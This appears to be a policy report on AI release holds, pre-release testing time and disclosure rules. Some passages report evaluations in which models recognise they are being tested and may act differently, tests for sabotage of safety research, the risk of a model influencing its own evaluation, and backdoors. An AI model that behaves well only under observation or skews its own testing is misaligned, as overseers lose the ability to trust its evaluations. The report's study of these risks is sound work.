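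Other outlets kept the decisions apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, correctly reports the training delay in its headline. The Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, lists the training delay, the internal limit and the release pause separately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also separates the training delay from the release pause, but mentions the internal limit only in passing. So the confusion was avoidable, but Amodei had put all the decisions into one essay of more than 4,000 words, and "delay" accurately described most of them.

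Amodei's account of the release pause also leaves gaps. He wrote that it began "recently", without giving a date, and that it affected "some" launches, without saying how many or which. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic had released updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Either the pause began after that day or Anthropic did not treat the updates as new frontier models, and the scope of the hold depends on which is true. Outsiders also cannot tell whether to count one hold, because Anthropic made one decision, or several, because it postponed several launches. Counting launches is better, because a developer could otherwise cover a year of postponements with one general decision and report a single hold.

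Outsiders learned of the measures at different times. The company's share prospectus mentioned the training delay in October, though most news coverage treated it as new on 30 November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported the release pause and the postponed launches based on the essay, after the launches had already slipped.

On 3 December, Rojas reported that pre-training was still due to start in January and that Anthropic's existing models remained available. The delay will last at least six weeks, but its full length will not be known until training begins.

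### Why there is no delay rate

These cases can't be used to work out how often developers delay a release. They include only holds that became public, and calculating a rate also requires the number of launches that developers planned, including those that went ahead on time and those that nobody outside the company heard about.

It can be difficult to decide what counts as a release hold. Suppose a developer plans ten launches in a year. Seven happen on time. One is late because a safety test went badly, and another because the company lacks the servers to run the model for customers. The developer cancels the tenth for safety reasons.

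| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many planned launches did the developer hold for any reason? | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| How many planned launches did it hold for safety? | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| How many of the models it released had it held for safety? | 1 of 9 | 11% |

A developer could truthfully publish any of the three rates as its "delay rate". The 11% rate covers only released models, so it leaves out the cancelled model, which is probably the most important case of the year. A count based on system cards would leave it out too.

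If the developer had never announced a date for the model that failed its safety test, and had never mentioned the cancelled model, outsiders would see nine releases, one of them late for lack of servers. They would calculate a hold rate of 11%, which matches the figure in the table but counts a different launch, and a safety hold rate of zero.

The total number of launches is easy to inflate. If the same developer also listed ten small updates, all released on time, its rate of safety holds would fall from 20% to 10% with no change in its conduct. A fair comparison between developers would need a common rule for which updates count, and METR's trouble defining a small update shows that such a rule would be hard to write.

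Planned dates are just as easy to adjust. A developer that chose its launch date only after testing had finished would almost never be late, even if it had spent two months repairing a dangerous model. One that set every date a month later than it expected to launch would look nearly as punctual. The developer has to record the planned date before it knows the results that might change it, and later changes should not overwrite the original date.

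A low rate of release holds would be hard to interpret even with perfect records. It could mean the developer found few problems, found them early enough to fix before the planned date, or released models despite the problems it found.

### Mixed motives

The invented developer had one reason for each hold. Real companies often have several, and the choice of which to announce is theirs.

Suppose a developer plans a launch for 1 May, but its safeguards are not ready until 1 June and it doesn't have enough servers until 15 June, when it launches. It could announce a 45-day delay for safety and cite a real safety problem, even though it would have launched on 15 June if the safeguards had been ready on time. The server shortage alone accounts for the last 14 days. If this were the launch that the invented developer postponed for safety, its rate of safety holds could be 20% if safety only has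 to be one reason for the hold, or 10% if it has to be the deciding reason.

It is better to record every reason for a delay, with the date each obstacle was removed, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. A single box for the "main reason" would leave the choice to the developer, which has an incentive to choose safety because that makes it look responsible, whereas a lack of servers makes it look badly run. A company can also have an incentive not to cite safety, if it fears that talk of a dangerous model will alarm customers or regulators.

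The blogger thezvi, a fairly sympathetic reader, raises this kind of doubt about Anthropic's record in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepts that the choices on Amodei's list, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost, and does not think any of them was a "nefarious" scheme. But he believes that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Amodei himself acknowledged that one could suggest ulterior motives for each decision.

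If a developer loses ground to competitors by holding a model back, that is some evidence that the hold is sincere. In his October post, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In the November essay he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These are a chief executive's estimates of his own company's sacrifice, though his reasoning is plausible.

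The share price is weak evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for eleven days when the essay came out. Its shares rose about 7% at the opening, according to Nolan, and 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. It is also hard to infer Anthropic's reasons for the decision from a later rise in its shares. The rise does suggest that announcing a delay need not hurt a company with investors, so the announcement alone does not prove that the delay was a sacrifice.

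### Holds that nobody announces

OpenAI had told people to expect its open-weight model, so it had to explain why the model did not appear. Developers have no such obligation for most launches. If a developer keeps its launch dates private, it can delay a release by two months without customers knowing.

Some of these holds become public later, as the Mythos dates did, or reach the press, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Nobody knows how many stay secret, and nobody can estimate the number from the known cases, because those are the ones somebody had a reason to reveal. The public knows that Anthropic pushed back launches in the autumn of 2026, but not which models were affected or when customers were supposed to get them.

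Without an earlier record of the launch date, a developer could also easily announce a hold on a launch that was never close. In a related complaint about the training delay, Tech Trenches says that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date.

A register of planned releases solves both problems. The developer enters each launch and its date in advance, then records every change and the reason for it. The register does not have to be public from the start, since launch dates are commercially sensitive, but the developer has to create it before a hold begins.

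Anthropic already keeps a similar public record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page lists a goal to develop an internal method of breaking the company's own safeguards that works at least as well as the outsiders it pays to break them. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027 and completed it on 6 October. The page still shows the original wording and target, so readers can see that Anthropic finished almost three months early. If Anthropic published the same dates for Mythos, readers would know whether February was the planned launch or only the month by which the model had been trained.

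## How much testing time says about safety

Publishing testing times is only useful if they tell outsiders something about how safe a model is. The argument that they do has three premises:

- testers who have more time find more problems
- what they find changes the developer's decision about the release
- outsiders have no better sign of how careful the developer was

### Whether more time finds more

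The best-known evidence for the value of testing time comes from complaints about OpenAI in 2025. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) appeared on 11 April, a few days before OpenAI released o3. According to TechBriefly (2025), the article's eight sources, who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, released in 2023, and testers found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months.

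The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to training models further on relevant data (fine-tuning) to bring out what they can do, then testing them for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still developing.

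OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and pointed out that no common standard required the fine-tuning tests.

The GPT-4 discovery is the most telling detail in the report, because testers who stopped after a week would presumably have missed it. But it comes from one unnamed person's account of one model. Testers in 2022 had little experience with such systems and may have spent much of those two months working out what to look for. Once they had the right test, they could have repeated it on the next model much faster.

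Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on outside access, try to describe more generally what evaluators can do in a given time. They cover only two testing windows, one of about one to three weeks and one of at least 20 business days, the benchmark in the EU's code. They have no separate category for anything in between, such as three and a half weeks.

With less time, evaluators can use basic prompting, red-teaming and public benchmarks, which reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build software to help the model with its tasks, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With more time, they can do all of this and run each test often enough to tell real results from chance, so they are more likely to find hidden capabilities.

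All of this is judgement rather than measurement. Charnock and colleagues drew on earlier literature and discussions with experts. Measuring the effect of time would require giving comparable teams the same model for different periods and counting what each team found.

The testing of Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, fits their judgement fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot, which was enough to compare it with the earlier models Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. According to the institute's findings, which Anthropic published in the system card, Opus 4.6 never sabotaged safety research in the tests. It refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. These results are useful for three days' work, but the institute had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and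 warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised them as tests.

Apollo Research ran into the same problem and gave no formal assessment. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. In a summary it wrote with Anthropic, it asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

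A few days can be enough to run existing tests, but a new problem needs new tests and therefore more time. Future models may need even more time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in short periods, such as those involving long tasks, memory or many agents working together.

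Fifteen months after the Financial Times report, testers were making similar complaints about the industry as a whole. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported that some had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share a single, capped connection to the model, so they could use up their queries well before the testing period ended.

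Cost was another obstacle. Larger tests use more computing power, and harder ones can be expensive to build. A longer access window would not cover those expenses. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

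### Objections to counting days

OpenAI's point about automation is serious, because software can run tests day and night, and a week of testing now may include more attempts than several months did in 2022. Anthropic had another model conduct and score about 2,400 investigations of Opus 4.6's behaviour. In a separate exercise, Anthropic ran twenty automated auditors at a time, then had a model read their findings and propose twenty new directions for the next batch. It repeated this about fifty times. Automation can therefore help devise tests as well as run them.

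People still have to decide whether the tests are sound and what the results mean, and haste makes this harder. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software testing it, analyse results and fix faults "under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. It did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

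Automation makes it misleading to compare GPT-4's six months of testing directly with a few days in 2025. Automation matters less when comparing developers in the same year, since they probably have similar tools.

A close variant of a tested model also needs less testing, so a short duration is reasonable if the difference really is small. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their most basic level of access might be enough for a minor update, though even that level includes 20 business days.

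A long testing period may reveal little if evaluators have poor access to the model. Even after months of trying, an evaluator who can only send questions and read answers may never find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues think such flaws are much easier to find with full access to the model's internal workings.

Better access can also partly make up for a short testing period. Some evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which lets them estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. But evaluators need time to use the extra access, and those with only a few days may not get through the documents they receive.

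A model that recognises tests can produce misleading results in a long evaluation as well as a short one. When the UK institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. If such a model behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test, a month of similar tests will produce the same reassuring result as three days, but with more data.

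When a model can recognise tests, extra time helps only if evaluators use it to change their methods, for example by making the tests more realistic or looking inside the model. When Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals that Opus 4.6 uses to represent being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Developing such methods takes time, which is why Apollo declined to give a verdict.

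METR raised an objection in 2025 that has no good answer, which is that serious harm may come before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing GPT-6 Astra for another month before release would not have prevented an attack that took place during testing. Longer testing may even increase the risk of such attacks if the test environment is not secure.

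One response is to measure the time before a model's first internal use instead. annawang proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. This would address harm from ordinary internal use, but not harm during training or the tests themselves.

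### Whether results arrive early enough to matter

Testing can affect a release only if the developer gets the results in time to act on them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing. Even one cycle requires time after the first results to fix any problems and test the fixes.

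Published dates suggest that outside evaluators often finish too late for that. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release. According to miclchen, the UK institute's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 ended at most one working day before the release. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before its launch in September 2024.

A few days are enough to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. Evaluators can report urgent findings before they finish, so developers may have had more warning than these dates suggest. Readers can tell little about an evaluation's influence from its length unless they also know when the developer received the findings.

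In most known cases where tests held back a release, the developer ran the tests itself. OpenAI slowed down GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal evaluations. In Astra's case, several days of testing were enough to raise concerns. However, most published testing times describe outside evaluations, whose effect on releases is harder to see.

GPT-4o shows how misleading a single duration can be. Outside red-teamers had access to the model for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, one of the longest periods on record. Yet Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites an earlier report that OpenAI had left its safety team little time to test the model. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. The company had reportedly sent invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests.

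OpenAI could have cancelled the party after a bad result, so the invitation does not prove that it would have ignored one. But if the launch date was already fixed in practice, the red-teamers' ten weeks mattered much less than they appear to. Both accounts can be true, and a reader who knew only how long the outside testing lasted would have had no reason to suspect that the internal process was rushed.

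### Other signs of careful testing

Developers could publish several facts that reveal more about their testing than its duration does.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader learns | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing duration | The most time the testers can have had | They may have had poor access or weak tests |
| Test coverage | Which dangers they looked for, and in which version | A long list can consist of shallow tests |
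| Depth of access | Which methods they could use | They may not have had time to use them |
| Results before and after safeguards | What the model can do, and how much of it the safeguards block | Weak tests give reassuring results |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue for publishing test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much harm the model could do if someone got around them or stole the weights, and the results with safeguards show whether they work. A model can look safe merely because it lacks dangerous knowledge, in which case nobody learns whether its safeguards would be good enough for a more capable successor.

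The four models in their example are now old, but the method still applies. They first measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that were too harmless to trigger the safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often the models complied.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on chemistry knowledge, the highest of the four models. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged by their chemistry knowledge alone, the two would have seemed equally dangerous, and knowing how long OpenAI had tested them would not have revealed the difference either.

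Such results have weaknesses too. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so their knowledge test was only a proxy, and they chose their thresholds for acceptable risk only for illustration. Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user who rephrases a request several times may get an answer the model refused at first.

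Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the tests.

Outsiders have better evidence than duration when developers publish it. Duration is still a useful check on that evidence because it is harder to present in a flattering way than a summary of results. The UK institute's finding that Opus 4.6 did not sabotage research is better evidence of safety than the length of the testing, which took three working days. But the length helps readers decide how much weight to give the finding, as does the institute's account of its limited scenarios.

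When a developer publishes neither its test results nor a description of the tests, outsiders may know only how long testing lasted. From that they can infer something about the opportunity testers had to find problems, but very little about the model.

### Reading short and long durations

A hypothetical example shows why short and long testing times have to be interpreted differently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain dangerous flaw. If it does, each day of testing has a 1 in 60 chance of exposing the flaw, so finding it takes two months on average. The table gives the chance that the model has the flaw after testers have looked for it and found nothing. The last column assumes there is only a 50% chance that the tests can detect the flaw at all.

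| Days of testing with no finding | Tests that can detect the flaw | Tests with a 50% chance of being blind to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 48% | 49% |
| 20 | 42% | 46% |
| 180 | 5% | 34% |

Five days of testing without finding the flaw give little reassurance, however good the tests are. After 180 days, the flaw is very unlikely if the tests are good, but the chance is still about one in three if they are doubtful. The figures are made up, and real tests don't have the same chance of finding a flaw every day, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

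After very short testing, a clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer can explain why so little time was enough. In the example, if automation let testers do ten days' work in one, five days without a finding would reduce the chance of the flaw to 30% with good tests. Thorough testing of a nearly identical earlier model would also be a good explanation. A short duration does not show that the model is dangerous, and it does not weaken a bad result. If testers find a serious danger on their first afternoon, the developer should act on it however much testing time remains.

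A long testing period shows only that the testers had an opportunity to test the model. They may have spent the time waiting for answers from the developer, working with an early checkpoint, or repeating tests that the model recognised. Even good capability tests do not cover every risk. According to The Decoder, METR warned after testing o3 that testing capabilities before deployment is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

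The difference arises because an access window limits how much work testers can do but doesn't guarantee that they do any. The date of Apollo's first access to Opus 4.6 shows that Apollo had at most 12 days to develop new experiments before the release, which makes its decision not to give a verdict easy to understand. METR's window of up to 28 days with GPT-5 left room for much more work, but readers have to consult METR's report to find out what it did with the time.

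## What laws, codes and company policies require developers to report

A law could require a developer to give testers enough time, to tell an authority how long the testers had, or to publish that figure. It could also require a developer to hold back an unsafe model, to tell an authority that it did so, or to tell the public. A developer can have any one of these duties without the others.

The EU's code of practice requires developers to allow enough time for testing, to hold back models with unacceptable risks, and to give a regulator some information about both. American state laws focus on what developers must publish, but they do not require developers to publish testing times or holds. None of the laws and codes described below would require OpenAI to publish the date METR got access to GPT-5, or Anthropic to publish that it held Mythos back.

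### The EU code and who has signed it

The EU's AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out one detailed way to meet these obligations. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

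Signing the code is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that signing involves less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance with the Act. In September 2026 the page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the chapter relevant to this report. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were not on the list. The Act can still apply to companies that have not signed, but they have to show compliance in another way.

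### The 20 business days

An appendix to the code requires developers to give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and methods. The standard covers both the developer's own teams and independent external evaluators.

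The 20 days are an example, so a shorter period is not automatically a breach, and a new kind of test may need longer. A developer that used well-established tests on a familiar risk could argue that ten days were enough. That argument would be harder to make for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised so many tests that Apollo Research wanted to develop new ones.

The wording describes active testing time more closely than an access window, because it refers to the time testers need to prepare, run and analyse their tests. On that reading, METR's work on GPT-5 probably fell short of the code's example, although its access window matched. The code does not specify which version of the model testers must have during the 20 days, or whether days spent waiting for the developer's answers count.

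The code also requires adequate access, computing power, staff and engineering support, so giving evaluators four weeks of tightly capped access would not meet the standard.

The 20 days apply to the full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the EU market. Earlier in development, the code requires only lighter checks at points the developer chooses, such as when the model reaches a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. These checks do not have to meet the appendix's standards, so employees could start using a model before anyone had spent 20 days testing it.

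External evaluation is compulsory unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. Those 20 days are for finding evaluators and don't determine how long they test.

### The exemption for similar models

To use this exemption, a developer compares the new model with a reference model that has already been through the code's process, or that was on the market before the code came out. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

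- it creates no materially different way for the harm to come about
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk
- it has no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk materially

Developers make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking.

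The exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because its developer built it to score higher. To address METR's difficulty in defining a small update, the code requires the developer to run some quick measurements first.

The developer of an exempt model does not have to use external evaluators or publish a summary of its assessment, but it must justify the exemption in a report to the regulator. Outsiders who notice that a new model had no independent testing may be unable to tell whether the developer used the exemption or broke the code.

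### What the AI Office learns about testing time

For each model, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must describe the "access and other resources" that internal teams and external evaluators received. The code lists time among these resources elsewhere, so a report that left it out would probably be incomplete. But this provision does not mention time or require dates. A developer could write only that its evaluators had adequate time, and the AI Office would have to ask how much.

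The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations available for such requests for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. It can also arrange for external evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which would be more useful because the evaluators know which days they worked.

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office does not approve the release in advance. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the developer went ahead with the release, but it does not have to describe the testers' resources. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after a release that outsiders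 had tested the model for only a few days.

### What the code requires for holds

Under the code, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the risks again and, as necessary, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits that the code sets, and must follow them even when a launch date is near.

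The duty to report a hold is weaker. The Model Report must describe how the developer decided to proceed, including whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision. A full account would probably mention a postponed launch, but it would not have to include the planned date or the length of the delay.

A developer that cancels a model before release does not have to submit a Model Report on it, because the duty is tied to putting a model on the market. The AI Office could still learn of the cancellation from the records of key risk assessment decisions that signatories must keep and produce on request. Those records should cover a safety hold, even an unannounced one, but the AI Office would first need some reason to ask for them. They would not necessarily cover a launch postponed for lack of servers.

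The AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know that a cancelled model existed, but not when the developer had planned to release it.

### What the EU public sees

Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards. It does not have to include testing times, the resources given to testers or how the developer reached its decision. The developer may also remove sensitive commercial information.

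An external evaluator controls the publication of its own findings, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of what an evaluator can publish if the developer agrees.

Without such details, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic, which has signed the code, met the 20-day standard for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of the model, but Anthropic's own staff had more time, and the company may have relied on other evaluators to meet the standard. The Model Report should help settle the question, but it is not public.

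### What California requires at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of three similar state laws. The archive AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its fuller duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. No later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report with:

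- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use
- summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and of their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps the developer took under its own safety framework

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

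The release date is the only date on the list. The item closest to testing time is the "extent" of outside involvement, where a developer could reasonably include the length of access. But a statement that two organisations had tested the model for biological and cyber risks would probably be enough to comply. The law does not mention planned dates, postponements or cancelled models.

Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then describe what kind of information they removed and why. They can omit testing times without explanation because the report does not have to include them.

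The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for use. In a staged launch, a restricted release to selected customers counts, so the report is due then rather than at the general release. Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. OpenAI's early access for GPT-5.5 is a borderline case because partners both used the model and gave feedback on it.

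Internal deployment does not trigger a report either. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. On a three-month schedule, a developer could start using such a model and release it before the next summary was due.

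### Duties that developers write for themselves

California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The state sets no minimum testing time and does not specify when a developer must hold back a model.

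If a developer promised in its framework to give outsiders 20 business days for testing, or to disclose every postponed launch, it would be legally bound to do so. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could violate this prohibition by claiming a month of safety testing when its evaluators had spent most of that month waiting for access, but it would not violate it by publishing no figure.

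### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's copy of the relevant section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, lists the same required contents for the transparency report as California's law, and the release date is again the only date required.

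Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office at least every two years. The statement must cover owners, addresses and contacts, along with "all the information required by the office". The office might be able to use this requirement to ask about testing times, although a filing every two years is badly suited to models released every few months.

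Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws, with a mandatory independent audit as its most notable addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text that preceded the signed law, requires the same transparency report, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Computers could then easily compare developers' summaries, but the summaries would not have to include a field for the length of testing.

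From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor has access to unredacted material and would notice if the developer had broken a promise about testing time, but would have no particular reason to mention testing time if the framework contained no such promise.

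The start date for the Illinois transparency reports is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, gives 1 January 2028. The engrossed text sets that date for the framework and the audit but gives none for the transparency report, which suggests that the report is due from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. However, part of the report summarises assessments made under the framework, which developers do not need until 2028.

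### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle examine testing records and postponed launches. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it creates no legal duty to allow time for testing or to report or publish that time.

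### What investors have to be told

A company that offers shares to the American public has to register them, usually on a form called an S-1. In its October 2026 S-1, Anthropic told investors about a delay to pre-training of its next model. A company could disclose a release hold in the same way.

Disclosure under American securities law depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business. Once a company is listed, its regular reports must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. Holding back a flagship model could create such an uncertainty, because competitors may win customers in the meantime.

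A company does not have to announce every material event immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. A company that told investors a launch was on schedule after deciding to postpone it would risk breaking that rule. If it had never mentioned a date, it could probably wait until its next regular report to disclose the delay.

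Securities law is a poor substitute for a record of safety holds because a hold's materiality depends on its financial effect. Postponing a profitable model for lack of servers could be material, while cancelling a dangerous research model with no expected revenue might not be. Materiality also depends on the company's size. A month's delay could be important to Anthropic's investors but barely noticeable in the accounts of Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from other businesses. Testing time would seldom be material by itself.

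### What companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying a model with each major release. The scope could include how long the tests took, but a list of tests would also satisfy the commitment. Because the commitment covers only decisions to deploy, it doesn't require OpenAI to disclose a decision to cancel a model. OpenAI's August announcements about GPT-6 Astra went further than the framework requires.

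When Anthropic presented its compliance framework for SB 53, it wrote that it releases detailed system cards with new models, covering their capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. The law made these previously voluntary practices compulsory. A system card need not have a section on how long testing took, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not have one.

Anthropic has proposed transparency legislation that would require companies across the industry to publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability. Before deployment, they would also have to confirm that they had followed their own safety framework. They would not have to publish anything about a model they never deployed.

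### Amodei's proposed waiting period

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build its successor. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted voluntarily.

A 60-day wait restricts only the use of a model for AI research inside the company. Its purpose is to slow the process by which each model speeds up work on the next, and it does not require 60 days of testing. A company could test a model for eight days, sell it to customers on the tenth, and still comply, as long as its researchers did not use it to work on its successor until the wait was over. A minimum testing period would delay the release but, unless it also covered internal use, would let researchers use the model from the first day.

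The extra time could still be useful for testing, because evaluators could look for problems before the model influenced its successor. Under annawang's proposed testing-only period, developers would have to use the time for testing.

To enforce the wait in a law like Amodei's, an authority would also need new records of when the model was ready and when researchers first used it to work on its successor. Neither date would show how long anyone had tested the model or whether the company had postponed its release.

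### One model under every rule

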